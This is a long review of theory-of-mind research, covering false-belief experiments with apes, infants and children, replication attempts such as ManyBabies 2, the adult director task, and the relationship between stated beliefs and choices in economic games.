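The first clear success came from a test in which apes were again observers. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans films in which an actor in an ape costume hid in one of two haystacks while a man watched. While the man was away, the actor moved and then left. When the man came back, the apes tended to look towards the haystack where he would wrongly expect to find the actor. Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, noted that the method came from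 research on infants. The result of that infant research has since become doubtful, because Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, could not reproduce it.

In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017) objected that the apes in the films needed only the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. The study tested whether apes could also use an understanding of belief when interacting with someone. The apes were participants who acted as helpers, but they had nothing at stake because they got a grape whichever box they opened.

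A man put an object in one of two boxes, and an assistant moved it to the other and locked both. The man watched the move in some trials and missed it in others. He then tugged at the original box, now empty, gave up and pushed both boxes towards the ape. If he had missed the move, he presumably wanted the object, so the ape should unlock the box that now held it. If he had watched, he must have had some other reason for wanting the empty box open. In the first study, 34 apes each had three trials in each condition. They unlocked the box with the object on 76.5% of trials when the man had missed the move and on 53.1% when he had seen it. In the second study, with 29 of the same apes, the figures were 72.0% when he had a false belief and 50.1% when he had left without ever seeing the object go into a box. The apes therefore did not simply unlock the box with the object whenever the man did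 not know where it was.

However, when the man had seen the move, the apes chose at random, though they should have preferred the empty box. Buttelmann and colleagues suggest that apes find it hard to see why anyone would want to open an empty box. A simpler rule fits all the results at least as well: if someone pulls at the place where he last saw a thing, get him that thing. This rule applies only when the man has a false belief, which would explain why the apes chose at random when he had seen the move.

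Apes passed one false-belief test as observers and another as helpers, but failed when they had to use another's belief to find food for themselves. Whether they took part therefore cannot explain which tests they passed. Competition had a striking benefit in the earlier work, but not in tests of false belief. Buttelmann and colleagues suggest that the prospect of winning food may have distracted the apes or made it harder for them to restrain themselves. The two successes are not fully independent, because 20 of the 34 apes in the helping study also watched the films used in the observer test.

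### Bonobos that point

Helping, begging and competing all require an animal to respond to what someone else knows. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested whether apes would also try to change what a partner knows. Three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco, watched an experimenter put food under one of three cups. A partner sat opposite, behind a barrier that had a window in half of the critical trials and blocked his view in the rest. The experimenter then removed the barrier, and the partner spent ten seconds looking over the cups and wondering aloud where the food was before he chose. If he found the food, the bonobo got it.

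Each bonobo had 24 trials of each kind. The odds that they would point were about three and a half times higher when the partner had not seen the food being hidden, and they pointed sooner. When they pointed, they usually chose the right cup. In another test, Nyota pointed more for an ignorant partner than when nobody was there, so he was not just reaching for the food. The experiment comes closer than the earlier ones to testing planning theory of mind, because a point can give the partner knowledge he lacks. Townrow and Krupenye leave open whether the bonobos wanted to change what he knew or only what he did.

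Catherine Crockford had found that wild chimpanzees give more alarm calls about a snake to companions who have not seen it. She told Michigan Public (2025) that the bonobo study was a "valuable contribution" and that at least two of the three animals had communicated more with an ignorant onlooker. Three is a very small sample, and these bonobos had unusually long experience of people.

Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, proposes that the bonobos had learned which behavior got them food. In earlier practice trials, the partner watched the food being hidden and always found it, so the bonobos learned that they did not need to point. The trials with a window were much like practice. With the solid barrier, a bonobo who did nothing would get the food only a third of the time, when the partner guessed right. Tauzin adds that in his earlier study,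 which included no such practice, apes could adjust their pointing but did not use it to inform ignorant people.

Gradual learning is a fairly weak explanation, since Townrow and Krupenye found no sign that the bonobos changed their behaviour over the trials. But the bonobos may have arrived with a habit of pointing for people and dropped it only where practice had taught them that it was unnecessary. They would still have had to notice whether the partner could watch through the barrier. Townrow and Krupenye say that his attention during the hiding was the only social cue available, whether the bonobos were reading his mind or his behaviour. A harder test would be whether bonobos are surprised when an ignorant person finds food under one of fifty cups on the first try. Surprise would show that they expect ignorance to have consequences they have never had to deal with.

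### Reading minds or reading behaviour

Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk have argued most forcefully that apes might pass these tests by following simple rules about behaviour. In *Chimpanzee minds*, they propose that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees could already form abstract ideas about behaviour, such as what usually happens after a dominant animal faces some food. On this view, which they call the "reinterpretation hypothesis", humans later added a second system that describes the same behaviour in terms of minds. If it is right, an ape could act as a person would without thinking as a person would. In 2015, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes wrote that after some 35 years of research there was still no consensus that any animal can attribute any mental state.

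In the feeding experiments, the simple rule would be to avoid food that a dominant has faced in its present position. Kaminski and colleagues called this the "evil eye" hypothesis and designed their game of turns to test it. A chimpanzee following the rule should have avoided the reward that the competitor had seen, whichever player went first. When chimpanzees went first, they did not avoid it, even in a further test where the competitor watched them choose. These results rule out the evil eye hypothesis, but the chimpanzees could still have followed a rule that the food the other player was facing is probably gone if he has already had his turn.

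Heyes suggested that colours and movements in the films might instead have drawn the apes' eyes to the right haystack, and recommended replacing the actors with inanimate objects. When Krupenye and colleagues replaced the actors with moving shapes in 2017, the apes no longer looked ahead to the corresponding place. This makes it unlikely that the apes were only responding to movement on a screen, but it doesn't show that they were thinking about beliefs. They could have been using a rule about where people go to look for things, which wouldn't apply to shapes either.

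A better answer is to give an animal information about what someone can see that it could not have got by watching others. In *The goggles experiment*, chimpanzees first learned from their own experience that they could see through one object but not another. In the test, both objects looked opaque from where the chimpanzee was, but the experimenter could see through one of them. The chimpanzees could tell which one only from their earlier experience, not from the experimenter's eyes or posture. They used that experience when competing with the experimenter, but not when they merely had the chance to follow the experimenter's gaze.

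Competition was not essential, however. Discover Wildlife reports a later study in which apes watched an actor behind a barrier. Apes that had previously found they could see through the barrier expected him to act on what had happened on the other side. Dogs in the 2024 study of novel barriers did not use their own experience in this way.

These results are still compatible with Povinelli and Vonk's hypothesis. An ape might learn what it can do from behind a particular barrier and assume that others can do the same, without understanding that they see. But it would have to apply what it learned about its own behaviour to someone it had never watched using the barrier. Doing so takes much more than remembering which cues have gone with which behaviour, and is close to what people do when they work out what somebody else can see.

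## Experiments with children

In 2001 Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julia Watson combined the results of 178 studies of the false-belief task. At two and a half, the youngest age covered, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. They did worse than if they had been guessing because they usually named the place where the object really was. Children answered correctly half the time at about three years and eight months, and continued to improve after that.

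In some of these studies, the child helped make the switch instead of just watching it. She was still an observer when she said where Sally would look, even if she had moved the marble herself. Helping raised scores by about the same amount for younger and older children, so it made the task easier without removing the age difference.

Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) argue that infants and toddlers first understand false beliefs in a practical way, by responding to someone who is acting on one. They think children can reflect on that person's perspective and predict what she will do only at preschool age. If this is right, children should succeed as participants, who deal with the mistaken person directly, years before they succeed as observers.

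### Infants who watch

The best-known early success came from an observer test. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, showed 56 infants an actor hiding a toy slice of watermelon in a green box, with a yellow box beside it. The toy or one of the boxes then moved, sometimes while the actor watched and sometimes while closed doors blocked her view. This left her with a true or false belief about which box held the toy. She then reached into a box and paused, and the researchers timed how long the infant kept looking. Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect. These infants looked longer when the actor reached into the box that did not match her belief, whether that belief was true or false.

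The infants cannot simply have expected her to go where the toy was, where she had reached before, or where she had last been paying attention, because none of these expectations fits the results of every version of the experiment. But only seven infants saw each combination of belief and final reach.

Onishi and Baillargeon admit that the infants might have learned that people look for things where they last saw them. They think this unlikely, because in other experiments infants also predicted where an actor would search when she had to work out the toy's location from clues. Southgate, Senju and Csibra raised another possibility in *Action Anticipation through Attribution of False Belief By Two-Year-Olds* (2007). Young children often expect an ignorant person to get things wrong, so an infant might be surprised that the actor chose the right box even if the infant didn't think she had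 any belief about the other one. However, Rose Scott and Baillargeon reported in 2009 that infants looked equally long wherever a merely ignorant person searched.

Southgate and colleagues avoided the problem by removing the object. Two-year-olds watched films in which a puppet put a ball in one of two boxes, each next to a window. The windows lit up, a chime sounded, and a woman reached through the correct window to get the ball. In the test film, a phone rang, the woman turned away, and the puppet left with the ball. Both boxes were now empty, so the children had no reason to favour either window unless they considered where she thought the ball was. An eye tracker showed that 17 of the 20 children looked first at the window that matched her false belief. The researchers excluded another 16 children, 11 of them because they had not looked ahead to the correct window during practice.

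Looking times are harder to interpret than anticipatory looks. In their meta-analysis *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) concluded that a scene's perceptual novelty and its conceptual novelty each have a separate effect on infants' looking. In *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020) repeated the looking-time task but brought in a new actor who knew nothing about the toy. Sixteen-month-olds expected her to act on the first actor's belief. They should not have expected this if they were tracking what a particular person believed.

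The results of another observer test are harder to explain without assuming that toddlers attribute beliefs to others. In *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (2022), toddlers watched two helpers each open a box for someone who wanted a toy. If the helpers had seen the toy move, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box that now held it. If the helpers had not seen it move, toddlers preferred the one who opened the original box, even though the toy was no longer there. The rule that people search where they last saw things does not explain why toddlers would prefer a helper who searches there.

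### Infants who help and point

In *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm*, Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009) devised a helping test, later given to apes, in which infants could act on their understanding. An assistant moves a man's toy from one box to another, either while he watches or as a trick while he is out of the room. The man then pulls at the empty box, puzzled. To help him, the child should open the box with the toy if the man missed the move, and the empty box if he saw it.

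| Age | Went to the toy's box when the man had missed the move | Went to the toy's box when he had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 10 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| 18 months | 18 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| 16 months | 20 of 25 | 11 of 25 |

When the man knew that the box was empty, most 18-month-olds still helped him open it, but the 16-month-olds were close to chance and the apes chose at random. The table leaves out many infants who would not help, including 18 aged 18 months and 26 aged 16 months.

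Seven of the twelve two-and-a-half-year-olds in the trick condition also tried to tell the man where the toy was, compared with one of the twelve in the condition where he had watched it being moved. Another girl told him as soon as he came in, and then opened the empty box he was pulling at. She seems to have assumed that he now knew where the toy was and must want something else. The researchers left her out of the results because she had in effect changed the condition she was in. This is only an anecdote, but it looks more like planning theory of mind than anything in the table, because she changed what the man knew and then revised her view of what he wanted.

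Allen suspected that children were responding to the trick rather than to the man's belief, because the assistant behaved sneakily only when he was away. As Buttelmann explains in *Calling for Careful Designs for the Evaluation of Interactive Behavioral Measures* (2017), Allen tested three- to five-year-olds with a woman who pulled at the box that held the toy, although she should have thought it was empty. If the children had gone by her belief, they should have concluded that she wanted an empty box and opened the other one, but they opened the box with the toy. Buttelmann replies that the toy and the woman's pulling both drew them to that box, and that young children may not realise that someone could want just any empty box.

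He also points out that infants have passed helping tests that involve no trick. In one, reported in *Eighteen-month-olds understand false beliefs in an unexpected-contents task*, Buttelmann, Over and colleagues let infants learn that certain boxes held blocks, then put a spoon in one. When an adult reached for that box, infants gave her a spoon or a block depending on what she believed was inside.

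Priewasser and colleagues raised a more serious problem, described in *Actions do not speak louder than words* (Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues, 2020). In their version, the experimenter missed the move as before, but pulled at a third box that had always been empty. He had no reason to think the toy was there, yet infants still opened the box that held it. They may have thought that someone who comes back and pulls at any of the boxes should have his toy. To pass the original test, they would also have to notice whether he had seen the move, because he needs no help finding a toy he watched someone put away. This requires them to tell a knowledgeable person from an ignorant one, but not to understand a false belief.

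Pointing gives infants a way to change what someone knows. Daniela O'Neill (1996) found that two-year-olds who wanted a toy were more likely to gesture towards it if their parent had been absent when it was put out of reach. Ulf Liszkowski, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello (2008) reported a similar result with infants as young as twelve months, who pointed to a displaced object more often when an adult had not seen where it went.

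These infants could also have succeeded by noticing who had seen what. In the helping test, the man has already pulled at the wrong box, and the child only has to make sense of what he did. Knudsen and Liszkowski (2012) set a harder problem by testing whether infants would step in before an adult made a mistake. They concluded that 18-month-olds did, and that the infants were responding to the adult's false belief and not just to her ignorance. To warn someone in this way, an infant has to predict the adult's mistake and act to prevent it.

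### Repeating the infant experiments

Many of these results have been hard to repeat. In 2018, Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy examined 65 published and unpublished studies and found that partial and complete failures outnumbered the successes.

Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018) twice failed to reproduce Southgate and colleagues' finding, with 48 children and then with 78, in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*. Kampis and colleagues also tried, with some of the original researchers on the team. Only about half of their toddlers looked ahead to the correct window even when nobody had a false belief. If toddlers don't anticipate an ordinary reach, the films cannot show what toddlers expect a mistaken person to do.

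Researchers on both sides of the dispute therefore set up a joint project, ManyBabies 2. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports its first main result. The project began with the simpler question of whether toddlers distinguish knowledge from ignorance. Viewers watch a cartoon in which a chaser pursues another character through a forked tunnel with a box at each exit. The fleeing character hides in one box and then moves to the other. The chaser either sees where it goes or is out of the room. When the chaser enters the tunnel, the researchers record which exit the viewer watches. Viewers who take account of what the chaser has seen should look more at the exit near the hidden character when the chaser knows where it is than when the chaser does not.

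The 703 adults did so. The full results in Zimmer's *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (2025) imply that adults looked at that exit about 58% of the time when the chaser knew and 38% when it did not. These percentages exclude time spent looking elsewhere. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did the opposite, looking at it about 56% of the time when the chaser knew and 66% when it did not. Their first looks gave only weak evidence of a difference.

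Schuwerk and colleagues find the toddlers' result puzzling and leave open whether it reflects what toddlers understand or only how they performed. The fleeing character moved the same way in both versions, but the chaser was on screen for more of the version in which it knew the hiding place. Toddlers may have watched the chaser and lost track of the fleeing one. Whatever the reason, they did not show the simpler distinction the researchers wanted to establish before testing false belief, so such looks are weak support for claims that toddlers understand belief.

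Participant tests have a mixed record too. In 2018 Crivello and Poulin-Dubois reported that they could not replicate the helping result, though Wenzel and colleagues judge from several attempts that it is at least partly replicable. Wenzel and colleagues repeated a different participant test, which Southgate devised with other colleagues in 2010. An adult puts two unfamiliar objects in separate boxes and leaves, and someone else swaps them. The adult comes back, points to one box and asks for the "sefo" in it. If she did not see the swap, she must mean the object that is now in the other box.

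In the original study, 17-month-olds usually brought the right object. Wenzel and colleagues could not reproduce this with 48 infants of the same age. They also found no evidence of false-belief understanding in three-year-olds, or in two-year-olds who took improved versions of the test; only adults showed it. After comparing the test with spoken false-belief tasks, they concluded that the test may even underestimate what children understand. Taking part seems to have made the problem harder here, because a child who simply follows the pointing finger will bring the wrong object, even if she could have said what the adult believed.

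### Planting a false belief

To deceive someone, a child has to create a false belief instead of responding to one that is already there. Michael Chandler, Anna Fritz and Suzanne Hala (1989) devised a board game in which a puppet hid treasure in one of several containers and left inky footprints on the way. The children had to keep someone else from finding it. Some as young as two and a half wiped away the footprints or laid a false trail to an empty container. Chandler and colleagues took this as evidence that children have a theory of mind well before the age of four.

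Beate Sodian and colleagues tested this interpretation in 1991 by asking children to mislead a competitor in some rounds and inform a partner in others. Switching between the two reverses the child's aim, much like asking Grace to keep Harold away from the truck. Two- and three-year-olds needed a lot of prompting, and they laid false trails for the partner as well as the competitor. They may have liked making and wiping away tracks without considering what anyone would conclude from them.

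In another experiment that year, Sodian compared deceiving a thief with obstructing him. The child could keep a puppet thief from stealing a reward by locking the box that held it, or by telling him the box was locked when it was open. Three-year-olds usually locked the box, but few lied. They understood that the thief wanted the reward and that they should stop him. Either they did not think of influencing his beliefs, or they couldn't bring themselves to say something untrue.

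James Russell and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation with their "windows task" (1991). A child and an opponent played for a chocolate in one of two boxes. The child pointed to a box, the opponent opened it and kept whatever was inside, and the child got the contents of the other. Only the child could see into the boxes, through windows on her side, so she could win the chocolate by pointing to the empty one. Four-year-olds generally did this from the start. Three-year-olds pointed to the chocolate and lost it, and many kept doing this for twenty rounds.

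Practice alone was not enough. Moore and Barresi (2017), in *The Role of Second-Person Information in the Development of Social Understanding*, argue that participants have privileged access to some kinds of social information, such as how another person's actions depend on the participant's own. This dependence was very plain in the windows task, because the opponent always opened the box the child pointed to.

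In 1994 Russell, Christopher Jarrold and Deborah Potel removed the opponent from the game. The child still had to point to the empty box to win the chocolate, but had nobody to deceive. Three-year-olds found this hard too, so their failure in the original game is poor evidence that they do not understand false belief. In 1998 Stephanie Carlson, Louis Moses and Hollie Hix found that three-year-olds deceived people more successfully with an arrow than by pointing with a finger. Children are used to pointing at what they want or what is really there, and using an arrow may make it easier to go against that habit.

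Poor self-control might also explain failure in observer tests. A child who knows where the marble is may find it hard to name anywhere else. Southgate and colleagues cite a version in which someone eats the object, so it no longer has a location, and three-year-olds then show some understanding of false belief. But the tendency to name the object's real location cannot be the only difficulty. Suppose Sally wants to avoid a spider that she wrongly thinks is in the basket. She will go to the box, where the spider really is. If children were merely drawn to the real location, they should find this version easy, yet Buttelmann notes that they pass such tasks later than the usual kind.

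If the real location is so distracting, it should make infants fail too. Southgate and colleagues discuss this objection and suggest that the word "where" in the spoken question makes young children think of the object. The helping study supports them to some extent. Nobody asked the 18-month-olds where anything was, and when the man knew where the toy was, 21 of 25 left it alone and went to the empty box.

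Carlson and Moses reported in 2001 that preschoolers with better self-control also did better on false-belief tasks. Self-control could help children show an understanding they already have or help them acquire it, and this correlation does not establish which.

### Choosing what to say

Persuasion is in one respect a fairer test than deception, because a child can usually persuade someone with the truth and doesn't have to hide what she knows. The hard part is finding a reason that will matter to the particular listener.

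Karen Bartsch and Kamala London (2000) told children what a listener believed and had them choose an argument to persuade him. For example, a father might refuse to buy a rabbit because he thinks that rabbits bite. The child scores by choosing "They're gentle," which answers his objection, over "They're quiet," which might persuade a father who worried about noise. Bartsch and London found that children did not reliably choose the fitting argument until they were older than the age at which children usually pass the false-belief task. Apparently, a child can know that someone is mistaken, and even what he will do as a result, without knowing which argument to use on him.

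Virginia Slaughter, Candida Peterson and Chris Moore (2013) asked three- to eight-year-olds to persuade a puppet, in their own words, to eat raw broccoli or brush its teeth, and scored the children's arguments. Children with higher theory-of-mind scores tended to produce more arguments. Peterson, Slaughter and Wellman (2018) also found a link in unscripted conversations, in a group that included deaf and autistic children, many of whom pass false-belief tasks late.

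These correlations suggest that observer scores are related to persuasive skill in childhood, but not that one causes the other. Talkative children may offer more arguments, and a child could tell any puppet that broccoli makes you strong, whatever that puppet believes. Having a child choose between prepared arguments is a better test of whether she is thinking about one listener's beliefs, but she doesn't have to search for an idea herself, which Ho and colleagues consider central to planning. Moore and colleagues think that, of the tests for children, persuasion tasks most clearly combine interaction with causal understanding, but they also complain that the choices are too few and too simple to reveal differences among adults. It would be more informative to ask a child to persuade two listeners with different worries in her own words and see whether she changes her argument.

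The helping and pointing studies fit Moll and colleagues' view that practical understanding comes first, but their tasks are also easier for the child. The puzzled man is already pulling at a box, and she only has to give him what he seems to want. Children who have to mislead a rival or find the right argument for a listener do not succeed years before they can pass the Sally–Anne task, and with arguments they seem to succeed later. It is uncertain whether the infants who helped understood false beliefs or only noticed who had seen what. The behavior of the girl who told the man about his toy and then opened the empty box suggests a way to find out. Experimenters could let every child correct the adult's mistake and then see whether the child helps him differently.

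## Experiments with adults

Nearly all adults can say where Sally will look for her marble, so they understand false belief. A three-year-old who acts as though everyone knew what she knows might lack this understanding, but an adult who does the same either did not use it or something else interfered. Experiments with adults are therefore useful for testing for a gap between what people can work out as observers and what they do as participants.

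### The director task

In 1977 Robert Krauss and Sam Glucksberg described a game in which one player told another on the other side of a screen how to arrange a set of drawings. Adults found it easy and made almost no mistakes. Boaz Keysar and his colleagues later adapted the game so that the players saw different things, and adults began to make mistakes.

Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, seated a volunteer and a "director" on opposite sides of an upright grid with 16 slots. The director was a research assistant posing as another volunteer. Covers on his side of the grid hid the contents of a few slots from him but not from the volunteer. Each round went as follows:

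1. The director received a photograph of how the objects should end up. It did not show the contents of the covered slots, so the objects in them were clearly not part of the game.
2. He told the volunteer which objects to move and where.
3. At some point he gave a scripted instruction that fitted two objects, such as to move "the small candle". The grid held three candles. He could see only the larger two, so he had to mean the medium-sized one, but the volunteer could also see a smaller one in a covered slot.
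4. A small camera on a headband tracked the volunteer's gaze, and another camera filmed the grid.

In control rounds the covered slot held something that did not fit the instruction, such as a toy monkey.

The 20 volunteers reached for the hidden object in 23% of the critical rounds and in none of the control rounds. They stopped themselves in about a quarter of those cases. In the rest, they picked up and moved a candle that the director could not have known about. On average, they looked at the hidden object about 0.6 seconds before they looked at the one he meant. They also took 1.4 seconds longer than in control rounds to settle on the right object. A few very slow responses inflate that figure, and the medians differed by 0.7 seconds.

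The volunteers may not have understood which objects the director could not see, so in a second experiment, 40 new volunteers put the objects into the covered slots themselves. They still reached for these objects in 20% of the critical rounds.

In *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003) made the director's ignorance even more obvious by having each volunteer hide an object, such as a roll of tape, in an opaque bag. The director then asked for "the tape", meaning a cassette tape that both could see. Volunteers tried to move the hidden object 30% of the time, and 71% of them did so at least once in four chances. The researchers also gave some directors a false belief about what was in the bag. According to *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* (2020), volunteers did no better with these directors than with ones who simply didn't know what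 was in it, although the task was now much the same as the one children face in the Sally-Anne test.

Keysar and colleagues concluded that adults do not reliably use their theory of mind to interpret what others do, even though that is its purpose. They think listeners often start with whatever fits the words from their own side of the grid, then use what they know about the speaker to correct that first interpretation. This saves effort, and it usually works because speakers choose words to suit the listener and correct misunderstandings.

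### Reasons to doubt the errors

Other eye-tracking studies suggest that listeners take account of the speaker's view earlier than this. In *The effects of common ground and perspective on domains of referential interpretation*, Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003) found that a hidden object interfered when it was identical to the one the speaker meant, but listeners were always more likely to look at the shared object.

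Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus (2008), in *The Role Of Perspective In Identifying Domains Of Reference*, used size adjectives to test whether listeners take the speaker's view into account before they hear which object she means. Suppose a listener can see a big duck and a small duck, and also a big box and a small box, but the speaker can't see the small box. The speaker has no reason to call the only box in her view "big". A listener who allows for this can guess from the words "the big" that she means the big duck. Heller and colleagues found that listeners narrowed their search in this way from the earliest moments.

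Dale Barr, who worked on both of Keysar's studies, interprets such results differently in *Visual world studies of conversational perspective taking*. He argues that shared knowledge strongly affects what listeners expect the speaker to mention. They may already be looking at shared objects when they hear the words, but not use that knowledge to interpret them. Keysar's second experiment fits this account. In the five seconds before the critical instruction, volunteers looked more at shared objects than at hidden ones, but once they heard it they searched both. Both sides accept that listeners use what they know of the speaker, but they disagree about when.

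The script may also have misled the volunteers. In *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*, Hawkins and Goodman (2016) argue that a speaker who knows her partner can see things she can't would normally be more precise and say "the cassette tape". Heller and colleagues had already objected that some scripted words, such as "the tape", suited the hidden object (a roll of sticky tape) better than the intended one (a cassette).

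Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, compared Keysar's original script with instructions that directors wrote themselves. In their experiment, 116 pairs of people played online, with directors typing the instructions. In the critical rounds, some directors had to send Keysar's wording, while others could choose their own. Listeners moved the hidden object in 51% of critical rounds with the script and 20% without it. Independent judges also rated how well each description fitted the two objects. The scripted words fitted the hidden object at least as well as the intended one, but the directors' own words fitted the intended object much better than the hidden one.

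Hawkins and Goodman call the errors successes of theory of mind, arguing that listeners were relying on a sensible expectation about the speaker. But a listener who never thought about the director would also make fewer mistakes when the description was better, so the drop in errors from 51% to 20% does not show that listeners were thinking about him. Even if a listener trusts the director to be precise, he cannot be asking for something he has never seen. Her trust explains why she didn't check what he could see, which is much the same failure that Keysar described, though a more excusable one.

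Hawkins and colleagues' later account is more plausible. They propose that taking another person's perspective takes effort, and that each partner decides how much effort to make by estimating how much the other will make. If so, listeners should try harder once they find that the director is vague. With scripted and unscripted pairs combined, errors did fall, from 43% in the first critical round to 30% in the fourth. However, listeners found out immediately when they had moved the wrong object and had to try again, so some may just have learned to avoid the covered slots.

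The directors provide better evidence that adults consider what a partner might know. In another experiment, Hawkins and colleagues had directors describe simple shapes, sometimes with part of the grid hidden from them. Directors gave more detail when part of the grid was hidden, although nothing they could see made it necessary. They were choosing words that would work for a partner who might see more than they did. Hawkins and colleagues allow that speakers may only treat a covered slot as a signal to say more, without imagining particular hidden objects.

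### Passing by ignoring the covered slots

A listener can also get a perfect score in the director task by ignoring the covered slots, without considering the director at all. Rubio-Fernández (2016), in *The director task*, argues that a good score may therefore show selective attention, the ability to concentrate on some things and shut out others. Someone with a poor score may have trouble with attention rather than trouble understanding other minds.

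To separate the two, Rubio-Fernández had 21 pairs of students, each with a "director" and a "follower", play on two computers. Each player saw a grid of four cells, one of them grey. The follower saw an object in her grey cell, but both players had learned that the director's grey cell was always empty. Halfway through, Rubio-Fernández secretly moved the director's grey cell, so that he could now see the object in the follower's grey cell. A director who saw an orange fish and a blue fish would ask for "the orange fish". The follower should have wondered why he mentioned the colour, since as far as she knew he could see only one fish.

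Sixteen of the 21 followers told Rubio-Fernández afterwards that they had suspected the director could see into the grey cell, and could give examples. Four others had noticed nothing odd because they had tried to ignore that cell. By Keysar's measures these four would have been ideal perspective-takers, but they had thought less about the director than anyone else.

The questionnaire asked followers directly whether they had suspected this, which may have suggested the idea to some of them. But the 16 had also begun to look at the grey cell more often towards the end of the game, before anyone questioned them. Rubio-Fernández learned who was thinking about the director by asking followers about the director's instructions. Their moves alone would not have shown this, because every follower clicked on the right objects throughout.

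Selective attention is unlikely to explain all the errors, because people do better when they can follow a rule that has nothing to do with what the director sees. Legg and colleagues (2017) report in *Error rate on the director's task is influenced by the need to take another's perspective* that people made errors in 3.9% of trials when they followed such a rule, compared with 16.7% and 10.0% in two versions in which they had to consider the director's perspective. The extra difficulty may still lie in working out lines of sight rather than in thinking about a mind. Rubio-Fernández describes a study by Idalmis Santiesteban and colleagues in which autistic and non-autistic adults performed about as well with a picture of a camera as with a picture of a director. She replies that a drawing of a person has no more thoughts than a camera, so the result is weak evidence about how people treat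 a live partner.

### Stated beliefs and play

Experimenters in the director task know what the volunteer did, but they rarely ask what she thought the director meant. Economists who study games often record both actions and beliefs. They ask a player what she expects her opponent to do, then check whether she makes the *best response*, the action that pays most given that expectation.

Suppose you and a stranger each choose one of three actions at the same moment. You think there is a 60% chance that he will choose left, a 30% chance that he will choose middle and a 10% chance that he will choose right. Your average payoff from each of your own actions is then as follows:

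| Your action | He goes left | He goes middle | He goes right | Average, given your beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 40 | 50 | 90 | 48 |
| Centre | 70 | 20 | 30 | 51 |
| Bottom | 10 | 80 | 60 | 36 |

Your best response is centre. Given the beliefs you reported, bottom would be a serious mistake, but top would earn you only three points fewer on average. If your real beliefs were 55%, 35% and 10%, top and centre would earn you the same on average. A small error in reporting your beliefs could therefore make a reasonable choice look inconsistent.

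To encourage careful answers, experimenters pay players for accurate forecasts, commonly with a *quadratic scoring rule*:

payment = a − b Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here a and b are fixed amounts of money, pᵢ is the probability that the player gave to action i, and xᵢ is 1 if the opponent chose that action and 0 if he didn't. With two actions, a player who thinks there is a 70% chance that the opponent will choose one of them can expect to lose 0.42b if she reports this honestly and 0.60b if she claims to be certain of it. Reporting honestly gives her the highest average payment, though someone who dislikes risk may do better to report something closer to even odds.

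Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter (2002) had people play a game with two actions for 60 rounds and state in each round what they believed their opponent would do. About 75% of the time, players chose the best response to their own stated beliefs. These beliefs differed a great deal from tallies of the opponent's past actions, and they explained the players' choices better than the tallies did.

Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker (2008) found much less consistency. Their players played 14 different games with three actions each, without learning the outcome of any. On average, players failed to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half the games.

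These two results are further apart than they look, since a player who picks at random will be right half the time with two actions and only a third of the time with three. Suppose that players follow their beliefs in a share s of their choices and pick at random in the rest. With n actions, the rate of best responses is

s + (1 − s)/n

For Nyarko and Schotter's players s is 0.5, and for Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's only a little over 0.25. Nobody divides their choices so neatly, but the calculation puts the two experiments on the same scale. The type of game matters too. Pedro Rey-Biel (2009) used games with three actions in which one player's gain was always the other's loss. In these games 73% of choices were best responses, which makes s about 0.6. It may be easier to act on a forecast when the opponent wants the opposite of what you want.

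Some inconsistency between forecasts and choices is harmless, or even sensible. A player may accept a lower payoff because she thinks it fairer to the other person. In Nyarko and Schotter's game, a player who always made the obvious move would become predictable, so she had a reason to vary her play. But Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker allowed for random error in both the choices and the stated beliefs, and still rejected the hypothesis that the same expectations lay behind both. Their players seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when forecasting his move than when choosing their own. Stating a forecast first also made little difference to how they played. They evidently considered the opponent's position when asked to, but often didn't when they acted.

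Trey Hedden and Jun Zhang (2002) studied how far ahead people reason about one another. In their game, two players take turns deciding whether to stay in a cell or move on to the next, and the payoffs depend on where they stop. The following is an example:

| Stop at | You get | Your opponent gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 1 |

You decide at A, your opponent decides at B, and you decide again at C. A short-sighted opponent at B will move to C because she gets more there. You will then move to D and get 2, so against her you should stay at A and take 3. An opponent who thinks ahead will realise that you would move from C to D, where she gets only 1, so she will stay at B. Against her you should move to B, because you will get 4.

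Hedden and Zhang asked players to predict the opponent's decision before making their own. Most players began by assuming that the opponent was short-sighted. Those whose opponent thought ahead changed their minds only gradually, as they saw her choices. Having both answers also let the researchers distinguish a bad prediction from a failure to act on a good one. They call such a failure a "rationality error", as when a player predicts that the opponent will stay at B but then stays at A herself.

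Adults can also overestimate their opponents. When Adam Goodie, Prashant Doshi and Diana Young (2012) simplified the game and made it purely competitive, players often assumed that a short-sighted opponent was thinking ahead. How deeply someone reasons in one game is therefore a poor measure of how deeply they can reason.

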